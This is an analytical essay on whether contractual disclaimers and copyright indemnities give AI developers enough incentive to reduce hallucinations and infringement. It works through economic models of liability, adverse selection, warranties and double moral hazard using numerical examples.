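Better checking can also lead the developer to make the AI less accurate. If the lawyer in the middle row caught 80 percent of hallucinations instead of half, the developer would raise accuracy only to 0.54. The share of clients harmed would still fall from 4 percent to about 1.8 percent, mainly because the lawyer would catch more hallucinations. De Chiara and colleagues show that the developer can cut its investment too far in response to better checking, because it ignores what the lawyer gains from a more accurate AI.

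### How well this describes AI services

The result depends mostly on customers not being able to observe accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues find that if customers could observe it, leaving the loss with the expert would produce the right amount of both investment and checking. They think it is realistic to assume that customers cannot, because developers keep their training data and system designs private, so outsiders know only roughly how good a standard model is. But a deployer can test a model on a few hundred of its own questions without seeing the training data, and how much customers learn this way is an empirical question.

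Zero investment is also an extreme prediction, since the expert buys only once. A real lawyer pays for a subscription and can cancel after finding that the AI invented a case, so a developer that disclaims all liability can still lose subscribers. That risk is a stronger incentive to reduce errors that customers notice. A lawyer who goes to trial on an AI's bad advice and loses may never learn that the advice was the reason.

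In another respect, the analysis may understate the problem because it assumes a single expert, whereas thousands may use the same AI. A developer liable to all of them would pay for each improvement once but owe less compensation to every expert. The investment that a disclaimer discourages could therefore be much larger than the $500 or $2,000 in the table.

The analysis mainly concerns harm to clients and other outsiders, but it also applies to losses that users suffer themselves. If the user bears the whole harm, as the furniture maker did when it paid $10,000 too much for timber, the outcome is the same as when the expert is liable, because the user has every reason to check and the developer has no reason to invest. If harmed outsiders cannot recover from either the developer or the expert, the result combines the faults of both rules. The developer does not invest, and only concern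 for reputation gives the expert a reason to be careful.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the developer is liable only if the expert has checked. This encourages checking, sometimes more than is worthwhile, and leaves fewer situations in which the expert alone should be liable. A court would have to establish whether the expert checked, and sometimes what the check found, which could be expensive. The researchers leave out contracts in which payments depend on whether harm occurs or whether the expert checked, partly because checking is hard to prove.

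They also assume that whoever is liable can pay. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2003) examines what happens when users cannot. It finds that making users alone liable for harm to outsiders is the best rule if they have enough money to cover it. Otherwise, users take too little care and manufacturers build in too few safety features. De Chiara and colleagues summarise the later version of the work as finding that making the manufacturer liable for whatever the user cannot cover may help. A user indemnity does the opposite by moving the loss from the developer to a deployer that may not have the money to cover it.

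Defenders of disclaimers reply that users can often check an answer more easily than a developer can prevent the error. The analysis accounts for this possibility, which is why holding the expert liable is only sometimes the better rule. It supports the critics' case against disclaimers only for users who have little to check or whose checks would catch few errors.

### Heavy users and a single price

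*Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2019) shows that a firm with market power can make its product too unsafe even when customers see exactly how safe it is. This can happen because the firm sets its price to keep the customer closest to leaving, who may care less about safety than the others do.

Suppose a developer sells an AI research tool for a flat annual fee. Half of its customers ask 100 questions a year and half ask 300. Each answer is worth $1 before counting errors, and one answer in 100 contains an error that costs the customer $20. The developer could halve the error rate for $15 per customer.

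| | Light user | Heavy user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the fix | $20 | $60 | $40 |
| Expected loss with the fix | $10 | $30 | $20 |
| Value of the fix | $10 | $30 | $20 |

The fix is worth $20 on average and costs $15, so the developer should make it. But to keep the light users, the developer can raise the fee by only $10, so it would lose $5 per customer. The heavy users would pay more, but the developer cannot tell who they are when it sets the fee.

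The developer would not voluntarily compensate users for errors either. Light users would pay $20 more for a promise of full compensation, but the payouts would average $40 because heavy users would claim three times as often. The fix would halve the payouts but cost $15, so the developer would still do better with a disclaimer. If the law required full compensation, the developer would make the fix, because spending $15 would save $20 in payouts.

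Hua and Spier prove this for a continuous range of customers. The firm disclaims all liability and underinvests in safety when heavier use brings more extra benefit than extra expected harm, or b > π**h. Here b is the customer's extra benefit per unit of use, h is the harm from an accident, and π** is the accident rate per unit of use at the socially best level of safety. Otherwise, the firm voluntarily promises some compensation and chooses the right level of safety. This could happen if the people most exposed to errors gained least from the product, as when novices trust an AI's answers too readily and get little useful work from it. The developer would then have a commercial reason to promise compensation, because doing so would attract the customers closest to leaving.

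The condition probably holds for many AI services, since someone who uses a tool all day gets more value from it and also encounters more of its errors. Hua and Spier give a similar example, in which heavy users of Facebook or Amazon benefit more but are more exposed to data leaks. They also say the argument applies to business customers, whose harm may be lost profit.

The single flat fee is a weaker fit. It describes a monthly chatbot subscription reasonably well, but developers usually charge API customers by the amount of text the model processes. If the developer in the example charged by the answer, both kinds of customer would pay up to 10 cents more per answer for the better tool. The extra revenue would average $20 a year per customer and cover the cost of the fix. Offering several versions at different prices would be less effective, because Hua and Spier find that the firm still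 disclaims liability on every version and makes only the version for the heaviest users safe enough.

Hua and Spier reach similar results when customers cannot observe safety, though the firm may then offer partial compensation to give itself a reason to take some care. Their main analysis concerns a monopolist, whereas several developers compete to sell AI models. They say that follow-up work extends the argument to imperfect competition, which is closer to the AI market.

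Full compensation is also not always the best remedy. If the firm does not serve everyone, making it pay more raises its price and drives away some customers who would benefit from the product. In one of their simulations, the best rule makes the firm pay about a fifth of the harm, and in another, where safety costs more, it makes the firm pay nothing. This weakens the argument for making developers pay in full, especially if higher prices would cut off people who use AI only a little.

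### Competing for customers who rarely claim

Choi and Spier (2014), in *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability?*, describe a way in which competition can reduce safety, so more competition may not solve the problem of a firm with market power. In their model, firms compete freely but cannot tell risky customers from safe ones. Customers know how likely they are to suffer harm, but they cannot see how much care a firm takes.

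In this setting, a firm's care depends on the damages it has promised to pay. As in the basic model of care, only full damages lead the firm to take the right amount of care, but full damages are worth most to the customers who have the most accidents.

Suppose a developer sells to two equally large groups of deployers, and an error costs any deployer $10,000. Careful deployers, who review the AI's answers, have a 1 percent chance of such a loss each year, and careless ones have a 5 percent chance. A developer that pays full damages expects to pay $100 a year to each careful deployer and $500 to each careless one, so it has to add the average, $300, to everyone's price.

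A rival offers to pay only $2,000 per error and adds $150 to its price instead of $300. Because it has less to lose from errors, it takes less care, which raises each deployer's chance of a loss by half a percentage point. A careful deployer switches because it would pay $150 and expect $120 in uncompensated losses, a total of $270, which saves it $30. A careless deployer would face a total of $590, so it stays. The rival collects $150 from each careful deployer and expects to pay out $30.

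The careful deployers switch to the rival even though they know its model is less reliable, because staying would mean subsidising the careless ones. The first developer keeps only careless customers and has to raise its price. This is adverse selection, the tendency of generous cover to attract the customers most likely to claim. Choi and Spier prove that no single contract for both groups can be stable. If a stable outcome exists, firms cut the damages they offer to low-risk customers just far enough to keep high-risk customers from choosing the same contract.

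Choi and Spier find that requiring full damages solves the problem when both low-risk and high-risk customers gain enough from the product to be worth serving. Firms can then no longer undercut each other by promising lower damages. Low-risk customers may be worse off, however, because they again subsidise high-risk ones. If high-risk customers cost more to serve than they gain, full damages can attract people who should not buy the product, and the best policy may be to require slightly less than full damages.

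One part of Choi and Spier's analysis describes AI services well. A developer can count a deployer's requests but cannot easily tell whether anyone reviews the answers. The first developer to promise full compensation for hallucinations could therefore expect to attract businesses that publish outputs unread. If developers could observe which deployers were careful, they could charge careful and careless deployers different prices, and in Choi and Spier's analysis the problem would disappear. A deployer's industry, past claims and type of use might give developers some of this information.

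Choi and Spier predict that high-risk customers will buy full cover at a higher price when both high-risk and low-risk customers are worth serving. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer that option in their standard terms, and adverse selection alone does not explain why.

In their analysis, a firm can also take different amounts of care for different customers. But an AI developer often sells all its customers the same model, so an improvement made for a bank with strong contractual protection also reaches a small business with none. This could protect customers who sign weak contracts, if enough others hold the developer to stricter ones.

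Critics cannot simply add this argument to Hua and Spier's, because the two make different assumptions about customers. In Hua and Spier's analysis, a monopolist disclaims liability when the riskiest customers gain the most from the product, even after subtracting their losses. Choi and Spier obtain their result when the safest customers' net gain is at least as large as that of riskier customers. Both patterns probably exist in AI, the first among people who use a tool heavily and the second among deployers who differ in how well they review outputs. A critic therefore has to say which customers a contract covers before using either argument against it.

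### Customers who underestimate the risk

In 1977 the economist Michael Spence dropped the assumption made so far that customers have correct beliefs about risk or at least make sensible guesses. As Daughety and Reinganum summarise his result, competing firms with no liability take the wrong amount of care if customers overestimate or underestimate safety. Strict liability, under which the firm pays whether or not it was careless, restores the right amount.

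The earlier $1 million fix, which cost $10 per customer and cut each customer's expected loss from $150 to $50, shows how this happens. If customers think errors are a twentieth as common as they are, they expect the fix to cut their loss from $7.50 to $2.50 and will pay only $5 for it. That is less than the $10 it costs, so the developer leaves the fault alone. A developer that had to pay for the errors would save $100 per customer in expected payouts by making the fix, whatever its customers believed.

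This fix costs so little relative to its benefit that the developer would drop it only if customers underestimated the risk at least tenfold. Smaller underestimates matter when the cost is closer to the benefit. If the same fix cost $80 per customer, the developer would drop it once customers believed the risk was less than 80 percent of its true size.

Geistfeld explains that the same mistake makes customers undervalue a promise to pay. Without the fix, full compensation would cost the developer $150 per customer, but these customers would value it at $7.50, so they would choose the cheaper contract with the disclaimer. The developer could then truthfully say that nobody wanted the warranty. Low demand for warranties therefore does not prove that customers are better off without them.

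Scheffman and Appelbaum (1980), in *Product Reliability, Warranties and Producer Liability, and Advertising*, extend Spence's analysis and conclude that sellers in a competitive market generally could not profit by telling customers the truth about reliability. A customer who learns that a product is less reliable than expected will demand a lower price or a better warranty, so the seller pays to provide the information and then loses money from it. Scheffman and Appelbaum also find that if customers' beliefs do not respond to actual reliability at all, the seller improves the product only until the marginal cost equals the compensation it has promised. A seller that has promised nothing makes no improvements, which is the same outcome that De Chiara and colleagues reach with customers who guess correctly.

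Scheffman and Appelbaum leave reputation out of this part of their analysis and acknowledge that it could make sellers more honest. Unlike the sellers they describe, AI developers openly warn that outputs may be wrong. But customers can't learn from a general warning whether to expect an error in one answer out of ten or one out of a thousand, and they need at least a rough error rate to decide what a more accurate model is worth.

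Making developers liable would not correct every effect of these mistaken beliefs. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (Polinsky and Rogerson, 1983) studies customers who underestimate their losses. Strict liability gives firms the right incentive to prevent accidents whether or not they have market power. But firms with market power sell too little, and strict liability does not correct this. If market power is large enough, Polinsky and Rogerson prefer a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took too little care. Firms still take the right amount of care, but customers bear the remaining losses, and because they underestimate those losses, they buy more. For AI, this would mean enforcing a disclaimer when the error was unavoidable, but not when the developer had skipped a worthwhile fix. A court could apply such a rule only if it knew how much care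 the developer had taken, which De Chiara and colleagues assume outsiders cannot see.

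## The view that disclaimers leave incentives sound

Defenders of disclaimers argue that errors cost a developer money whether or not anyone can sue. Customers who expect to lose money on false answers will pay less for the model or buy another one. On this view, the contract affects only who bears the loss after an error, and the loss often falls on the right party.

### Customers who can judge a model

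An early version of this argument appears in Hamada's *Liability rules and income distribution in product liability* (1976). In the Coasean benchmark, if buyers can see how safe a product is, the seller spends the right amount on safety whoever is liable.

Geistfeld explains that weak competition does not necessarily change this result. If a monopolist cut its safety spending by $1 below the efficient level, expected losses would rise by more than $1, so an informed buyer would pay over $1 less. The monopolist therefore earns more by selling a safe product at a high price. But this reasoning assumes that customers are alike. In Hua and Spier's model, a monopolist makes its product less safe than it should be because its customers differ and it charges them all the same price.

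Customers don't need to know the exact risk, because their mistaken beliefs lead the seller to spend too little on safety only if they undervalue it. Geistfeld thinks buyers of ordinary products usually do, because most never have an accident and conclude that there is little to worry about. But he also cites research in which people overestimate risks that have been pointed out to them. AI developers warn in their terms, and often on screen, that models can give false answers, and regular users come across such answers themselves. Hallucinations are therefore probably harder to overlook than a fault that injures one buyer in 10,000.

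### The same wrong dose in a novel and in a clinic

In 1981 the legal scholar George Priest argued that a warranty should put each loss on the party that can prevent it or insure against it more cheaply. Excluding a loss from the warranty can therefore be efficient if the buyer can avoid it more cheaply than the seller.

This argument suits general-purpose models well, because the developer sells one model for thousands of uses and usually cannot see what depends on an answer. Suppose a model gives the wrong dose of a heart drug once in every 1,000 answers. A novelist who prints the wrong figure loses perhaps $10 of time answering a reader's complaint. A clinic that gives a patient the wrong dose must pay $500,000. Either can check the figure against the drug's label for $3 of someone's time, which catches 99% of errors.

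| | Novelist | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one wrong figure | $10 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss per answer without a check | $0.01 | $500 |
| Expected loss per answer with a check | $0.0001 | $5 |
| Cheapest choice | No check, total cost $0.01 | Check, total cost $8 |

With a disclaimer, both make the cheapest choice. The developer could not have chosen for them, because they typed the same question.

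Now suppose that the developer has to pay for every loss, and that one dosage question in 100 comes from a clinic. De Chiara and colleagues show that users may stop checking answers when someone else pays for the losses. If the clinics did so, the developer would owe about $5 per answer on average and would have to add that to its price. The novelist would then pay $5 for cover worth one cent to her. Most novelists would leave, and the price for the clinics would rise towards $500. Even if every clinic kept checking, the developer would have to add six cents per answer, which is six times what the cover is worth to the novelist.

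The example is a good argument against unlimited liability, but it does not show that developers should pay nothing. If the developer covered losses up to $1,000 per error, each clinic would still bear $499,000 of a $500,000 loss, so it would keep checking. Payouts would average about one cent per answer, although a $10 claim would cost more to handle than it was worth.

Such a small promise would give the developer little extra reason to improve the model, so most of the incentive would have to come from what clinics will pay for a better one. Halving the error rate would save a clinic $2.50 per checked answer but would save a novelist only half a cent. A developer that sold clinics a separate product could charge them for the improvement. If it charged everyone the same price, it could raise that price by only half a cent before the novelists started to leave. So the variety of uses that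 makes uniform liability so expensive also weakens the price incentive that defenders of disclaimers rely on.

A developer also learns more about the stakes when it sells a separate product. OpenAI knows that the buyers of its healthcare version of ChatGPT treat patients, yet its terms still require them to verify the information every time. Priest's principle could justify those terms if hospitals can catch errors more cheaply than OpenAI can prevent them, but OpenAI can't claim that it didn't know how the answers would be used.

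Priest's principle also counts against some disclaimers. If the model regularly confused milligrams with micrograms, the developer could correct the fault once, while clinics would have to spend $3 checking every answer to catch it. At a million answers a year, the checks would cost them $3 million. A blanket disclaimer excludes liability for such faults as well as for the occasional slip that a user can catch more cheaply than the developer can.

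### When checking gets expensive

Looking up one dose takes about a minute, but reviewing the work of an agent that has read forty patient records and changed three prescriptions takes much longer, because the reviewer has to reconstruct what the agent did and why.

A review saves the clinic $495, so the clinic should still pay for one that costs less than that. Businesses with moderate stakes are more likely to stop reviewing. If an error costs a business $10,000, its expected loss at the same error rate is $10 per task. A $3 review reduces that loss to 10 cents, for a total cost of $3.10. If the review costs $12, the business is better off skipping it and accepting the $10 expected loss.

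As agents take on longer tasks, more businesses will probably reach this point. The user can then no longer catch errors more easily than the developer can, and Priest's principle starts to favour making the developer bear the loss. The contracts don't reflect this reasoning. The coding-tool terms that Treude examined treat whatever an agent does as the user's own use of the service, however little the user has reviewed.

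### Markets, regulators and the cost of lawsuits

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) ask how much liability adds to safety when customers and regulators already put pressure on a firm. Their argument does not require perfectly informed customers. They discuss manufacturers' liability for injuries to customers, which is wider than contractual disclaimers, but their reasoning applies to both.

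Polinsky and Shavell give examples of how severely customers can punish a firm. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35 percent to 5 percent after contaminated capsules killed seven people in 1982. Audi's US sales fell by 69 percent after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, which a government study later blamed on the drivers. Customers also reward safety, and Volvo's reputation for it has allowed the company to charge more for its cars. They add that studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine found no measurable gain in safety when liability grew.

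Polinsky and Shavell weigh this possibly small benefit against the high cost of lawsuits. They imagine a product that costs $10 to make and causes $1 of harm on average. If liability adds 40 cents in legal costs for the seller and 40 cents for the buyer, the product effectively costs $11.80, and someone who values it at $11.50 will not buy it. Buyers who underestimate the danger can still benefit from a higher price, because it discourages them from buying products that are not worth the risk. But Polinsky and Shavell calculate, on simple assumptions about demand, that this benefit outweighs the harm from legal costs only if these buyers underestimate the risk by more than half.

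Legal costs may also explain why firms disclaim liability even though doing so might suggest that their product is bad. *Liability, Disclaimers, and Adverse Selection*, a post first published on the economics site Econlib, gives the example of a parking garage where one customer in 1,000 suffers damage. Each lawsuit costs the garage $100,000 but leaves the customer only $10,000 better off. By disclaiming liability, the garage saves $100 per customer, while each customer gives up cover worth $10. If the garage also cuts its price by $30, it gains $70 and the customer gains $20. Even a garage with twice the normal risk could win customers with a large enough price cut.

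The ten-to-one ratio in this example is extreme. If legal costs equalled what victims receive, as Polinsky and Shavell assume in their calculation, the garage would save $20 by removing cover worth $10. Both sides could still gain, but by much less. The post concludes that liability must be very inefficient if nearly every firm disclaims it. But nearly every firm would also disclaim liability if customers ignored the clause, in which case no firm would need to cut its price.

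Polinsky and Shavell say that market pressure works best on widely sold products, such as the leading chatbots, because journalists and regulators watch them closely. The two also say that market pressure works badly when losses are small, rare, slow to appear or hard to trace to the product. The furniture maker that overpaid for timber might never learn that a false report was the reason. Regulation is a weaker substitute for liability with AI than with drugs, because no US agency has to approve a general-purpose chatbot's accuracy before it goes on sale. But Polinsky and Shavell point out that if buyers and regulators lack the information to see that a precaution is worthwhile, a court may lack it too.

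Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, answer that this comparison is unfair because critics of liability demand statistical proof that lawsuits make products safer but accept a handful of stories about lost sales as evidence that markets do. Few studies of the effect of lawsuits exist, and most use rough data. Markets can also react too late. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall.

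Goldberg and Zipursky also doubt that markets and regulators would work as well without lawsuits. A case can uncover facts that journalists report and regulators then act on. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge this effect but give it little weight. The effect may matter more for AI, because a developer can know far more about its model's errors than anyone outside the company. If disclaimers prevent most claims, fewer of those facts will come out in court. The terms of more than half the products Newman and Sawicki surveyed also send disputes to arbitration, which is usually private.

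Goldberg and Zipursky argue that even if lawsuits did duplicate regulators' work, that would be as much a reason to cut regulation as to cut liability.

One of their objections helps the defenders of AI disclaimers. They say that studies of aircraft reveal little about ordinary products, because the same engineering that lets a plane fly also keeps it from crashing, so manufacturers would invest in it even without the threat of lawsuits. Language models are similar, since the work that makes their answers correct is much of what makes them worth buying. The aircraft evidence may therefore apply better to AI than to ordinary products, at least for errors that users notice.

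### Japanese manufacturers that chose strict liability

Defenders of disclaimers argue that if customers want protection from errors, some sellers will offer it without a legal requirement. Ramseyer, in *Products liability through private ordering*, finds support for this in Japan. Until July 1995, a Japanese consumer injured by a product generally had to prove that the manufacturer had been negligent. Yet for nearly two decades before then, many manufacturers had voluntarily accepted strict liability under the SG system. Ramseyer says they did so to attract buyers who wanted the protection.

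Ramseyer regards strict liability as insurance that comes with the product. If buyers value the insurance at more than it costs, sellers have a reason to include it. A law that makes every seller include it forces buyers who value it at less than it costs to pay for it anyway or go without the product.

Ramseyer considers the objection that cover for rare accidents is worth too little for firms to compete over it. In his hypothetical, three in every ten million disposable lighters explode, and each explosion causes an injury valued at about $150,000. Cover would cost about 4.5 cents per lighter, which seems too little to justify designing and advertising a special contract. Ramseyer thinks the Japanese experience suggests that firms may offer such contracts anyway, though he calls the evidence tentative.

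Applied to AI, his reasoning suggests that developers don't promise accuracy because customers would not pay enough to cover the cost of the promise. Their copyright indemnities show that they can write such promises when they see a reason to.

Japan is an imperfect comparison, however. Its system grew out of a 1973 statute that created a Product Safety Council with power to set standards for certain hazardous goods, so the market alone did not produce it. Ramseyer also notes that Japanese courts already applied something close to strict liability in some areas, where a firm that volunteered would have given up less than it seems. And a lighter can do only a few kinds of harm, whereas a wrong answer can cost anything from nothing to $500,000. The Japanese case shows that sellers sometimes volunteer for liability, but it gives little guidance on whether an AI developer would, especially since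 careless deployers would be the most eager to buy such cover. Ramseyer regards this last concern, adverse selection, as one of several questionable empirical claims that supporters of mandatory liability make.

### A developer that pays for no accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines how much a developer invests if it bears no liability for accidents and suffers no damage to its reputation. Only the deployers lose money when the AI fails, as when a travel agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. One developer sells to several competing deployers, and events run in this order:

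1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each deployer negotiates its fee with the developer.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers compete for customers.

The combined cost of production and accidents, per unit of a deployer's output, is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the deployer's own safety training and n is the developer's, where n = 1 means the developer does nothing beyond the baseline. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general training helps a particular business less than training on that business's own data. The parameter a is the cost that training cannot remove, b measures how expensive errors are, and β measures how quickly training reduces them.

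The developer invests because a safer model saves deployers money, and it can recover part of that saving through its fees. Suppose there are m deployers, each pays a flat fee, and each would otherwise do some training of its own. From Tsoy's results, the developer then invests only if

m × φ × ρ × λ > λₚ

where φ is the developer's bargaining power, λ is the cost of a unit of training for a deployer and λₚ is its cost for the developer. A developer therefore invests if it has many customers, bargains well and can train cheaply in ways that help most of them. Otherwise it leaves all the extra work to the deployers.

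The next table applies Tsoy's formulas to invented numbers. Training costs the same for everyone, φ and ρ are both 0.5, and β is 1. Each deployer wants a total safety level of at least 5, and the market grows with the number of deployers so that this target stays the same.

| Number of deployers | Safety level from the developer | Added by each deployer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 (baseline only) | 4 | 5 |
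| 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 0 | 6.3 |

With ten deployers, the developer's work does not make the final products any safer, because each deployer does less of its own. Together, the developer and deployers pay for 30.25 units of training, although the developer could achieve the same safety alone with 24. The developer doesn't take on all the training because it would receive only half of what the deployers saved. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem, because the deployers would together be willing to pay the developer to do more, but each negotiates separately.

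Tsoy then moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer. The developer raises its fees to match, and nobody's investment changes, much as in Hamada's result. Adding new liability, by contrast, can increase investment if training can prevent most errors. If it can't, the extra cost may reduce investment by making the whole business less profitable.

The developer also invests more when deployers pay a flat fee than when they pay by the amount of text processed. Developers usually charge API customers by the amount of text, so the incentive may be weaker in practice than the table suggests.

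De Chiara and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that a developer free of liability invests nothing. The results differ mainly because of what customers can see. In Tsoy's analysis, deployers know how much training the developer has done before they agree on a fee. That analysis also leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare does not count harm to consumers. It therefore supports the defenders' view mainly where deployers can test what they are buying and have to pay for its failures.

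### People who never agreed to the terms

Polinsky and Shavell themselves recognise that the defenders' argument is weakest for harm to outsiders, and they conclude that the case for liability is stronger there. A pizza parlour loses business if its food poisons customers, but probably not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the spill to $23.6 billion in the next.

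The timber yard in the earlier example is a stranger in this sense, and so is the clinic's patient. The clinic checks each dose because it expects to pay $500,000 if it harms someone, but it will pay only if the patient can trace the injury to the wrong dose and the clinic has the money. Suppose the clinic pays for only one such injury in 200. Its expected cost from an unchecked answer then falls from $500 to $2.50, which is less than the $3 cost of a check. The clinic no longer has a financial reason to check, and the patient, who never signed the contract, bears most of the loss.

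## The view that copyright indemnities strengthen incentives

Large developers have promised business customers that they will pay if someone outside the contract, such as a photographer whose picture appears in a model's output, sues the customer for using that output. Supporters of these copyright indemnities argue that they lead developers to build models that infringe less often. Customers may take the promise as evidence that the model is unlikely to infringe and reward the developer for it. The prospect of paying claims may also push the developer to take more care after the sale. Economists developed both ideas for ordinary warranties.

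### An indemnity as evidence of a clean model

According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), fear of copyright suits discourages developers from disclosing their training data. Customers therefore cannot easily find out whether an image generator was trained on licensed photographs or on pictures scraped from the web, and they have little besides the indemnity to judge by.

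Wehrt (1998), in *Warranties*, explains how a promise to pay can fill this gap. The same promise costs less for a seller whose product rarely fails, because that seller expects fewer claims. The table applies his reasoning to two developers, using invented figures in which each claim costs $200,000 to defend and settle.

| | Licensed training data | Scraped training data |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per customer before claims | $110 | $100 |
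| Chance that a customer faces a claim in a year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected cost of claims per customer | $2 | $20 |
| Price with an indemnity, at cost | $112 | $120 |

Without an indemnity, the developer with licensed data sells nothing. Customers will not pay $110 for its model, because the other developer could also charge $110 and make the same claims about its data. With an indemnity, the model trained on licensed data is cheaper, at $112 against $120.

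This depends on the price of licences. If licences raised the first developer's cost to $125, it would have to charge $127 with an indemnity. The scraping developer would offer the same indemnity at $120 and win the market, so customers would get the model that infringes ten times as often.

The result of the best-known version of the argument fits this view even less well. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a single seller who knows how often its product fails and risk-averse buyers who do not. A working product is worth b₁ to the buyer and a broken one b₂. A full warranty pays the difference, b₁ − b₂, if the product fails, so the buyer is equally well off either way and does not need to know the failure rate.

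Full cover is also the best deal for buyer and seller together, because the seller can spread the risk over many sales. A seller would offer less only if it expected to earn more by doing so, and that extra profit can only come at the buyer's expense. Sensible buyers therefore refuse anything less than full cover, so every seller offers it, whether its product is good or bad.

In Grossman's model, buyers learn nothing about quality from a full warranty and would draw a conclusion only if it were missing. He contrasts this with an earlier model by Spence, in which many sellers compete and the better ones offer larger warranties. The market for business AI now looks more like Grossman's result, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all promise some copyright cover. A buyer cannot use the promise to tell which of their models infringes least.

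### The claim that an indemnity is a receipt

Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) take the opposite view in *Dream Machine*, a book about AI in the creative industries. They call an indemnity a "receipt" showing that the vendor obtained its training data with consent, and they advise creative businesses to ask every vendor for one. They say that the companies offering indemnities are, without exception, the ones that invested most in licensing, and they list Adobe, Microsoft, Google and IBM.

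The claim is most convincing for companies that already sell licensed content. According to *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), Getty Images offers a generator trained on its own licensed library and advertises its legal protection and payments to contributors. Adobe likewise markets an indemnity for eligible business versions of Firefly. However, Woodbridge and O'Hare mention criticism that Adobe's training set included AI-generated stock images.

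OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, although both also indemnify business customers. Both companies' training data is disputed. *Dream Machine* itself reports that a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over training data and that Universal Music sued Anthropic for $3 billion. Microsoft is also an awkward example, because its indemnity covers tools that run on OpenAI's models, according to a Financial Times article from about early 2024 carried by the NZ Herald. If Microsoft's indemnity is evidence that training data was licensed, it is evidence about data that OpenAI collected.

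An indemnity is better evidence of a developer's wealth than of its training data, because a rich developer with a risky model can make the same promise as a careful one. In the table, the scraping developer expects to pay $20 per customer, which any developer that earns more than that on each sale can afford. A small developer that chose its data carefully may find it harder to make a convincing promise. If it has $5 million in assets, it could pay for only 16 judgments of $300,000, so a cautious customer would give its indemnity less weight.

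Indemnities may be more informative for comparing products from the same company, since OpenAI and Google exclude beta and preview versions. The companies may be withholding cover from the models whose risks they understand least, or they may not want to take on liability for products that earn little.

### An indemnity as a commitment to take care

An indemnity could improve a developer's behaviour even if customers learned nothing from it, because the developer would have to pay for later infringements. De Chiara and colleagues suggest this in a short passage on copyright. They apply their hallucination model to a user who is composing music or writing code and does not know whether the AI has copied protected work. They write that Microsoft's pledge could "even work as a commitment device for Microsoft to invest more" in avoiding infringement.

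In the paper's model, an indemnity restores the incentive to be careful that a disclaimer removes, because the developer again bears the cost of its own carelessness. Customers can infer this, so they will pay more for the product, and the higher price may cover the cost of the indemnity. The paper is theoretical and does not measure whether Microsoft's tools infringed less after the pledge.

The extra incentive may also be small. A copyright owner can sue the developer directly over training, with or without an indemnity, so the indemnity adds only the cost of claims against customers. These claims may be rare, in which case the indemnity gives the developer little reason to change anything. The Financial Times article said that suits against users could be hard to win, and quoted a lawyer who said that the cloud companies had become more confident that infringement would be very uncommon.

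### When the customer's care matters too

Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, study products whose performance depends on both the seller and the buyer. In the version that Wehrt sets out, each side looks only at its own costs:

seller minimises x + p(x, y)·w

buyer minimises y + p(x, y)·(L − w)

The seller spends the right amount on care only if the warranty covers the buyer's full loss from a failure, and the buyer does so only if the warranty pays nothing. No single payment achieves both, so the two sides normally settle on partial cover.

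Copyright infringement by AI fits this description reasonably well. *DevLicOps* (2025), a paper on licensing risks in AI-generated code, cites research that coding assistants reproduce more of their training data when the model is larger and when the data contains duplicates, both of which the developer controls. They also do this more often when users write more and longer prompts.

Suppose a customer's expected loss from copyright claims, in dollars a year, is 500 − 20√x − 20√y, where x and y are the amounts the two sides spend on care. The next table shows what the developer and the customer each spend when the developer pays none, half or all of the loss. The last row adds a condition.

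| What the developer pays | Developer's care | Customer's care | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $100 | $300 | $400 |
| Half | $25 | $25 | $300 | $350 |
| Everything | $100 | $0 | $300 | $400 |
| Everything, if the customer spends $100 on care | $100 | $100 | $100 | $300 |

Half cover works better than full cover because both sides make some effort. The conditional promise works better still. The customer spends $100 to keep the indemnity because losing it would cost at least $200, and the developer takes full care because it pays for whatever goes wrong. Cooper and Ross (1988), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, find that a two-period warranty can also reach the ideal result under certain assumptions, but AI developers rely on conditions instead.

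A condition has the effect shown in the last row of the table only if the customer can meet it and a court can check that they did. The requirement to leave filters on meets both criteria, because the customer controls the setting and the developer's logs record it. The exclusion for infringement that the customer should have known about is harder to apply, because a customer who receives an unfamiliar photograph may have to argue about whether a careful person would have recognised it.

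Other conditions withdraw cover without encouraging customers to take any useful care. In early 2024, according to the Financial Times article, Google's indemnity did not cover models that customers had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own data. Amazon covered fine-tuned versions of its Titan models unless the fine-tuning had caused the infringement. Amazon's condition gave customers a reason to choose their data carefully, whereas under Google's they lost cover however carefully they chose it. *DevLicOps* advises firms that rely on indemnities to adopt "indemnity preserving practices".

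*Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of generative AI terms, points out that users control little of the process. The company chooses the training data and the model, and it adds hidden instructions, called system prompts, to each user's request. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) likewise argues that holding users strictly liable for all infringement would be unfair and ineffective. It proposes an indemnity with no conditions on the user. The provider would pay whenever the copied work appeared too often in its training data, which experts for both sides could determine by examining the data.

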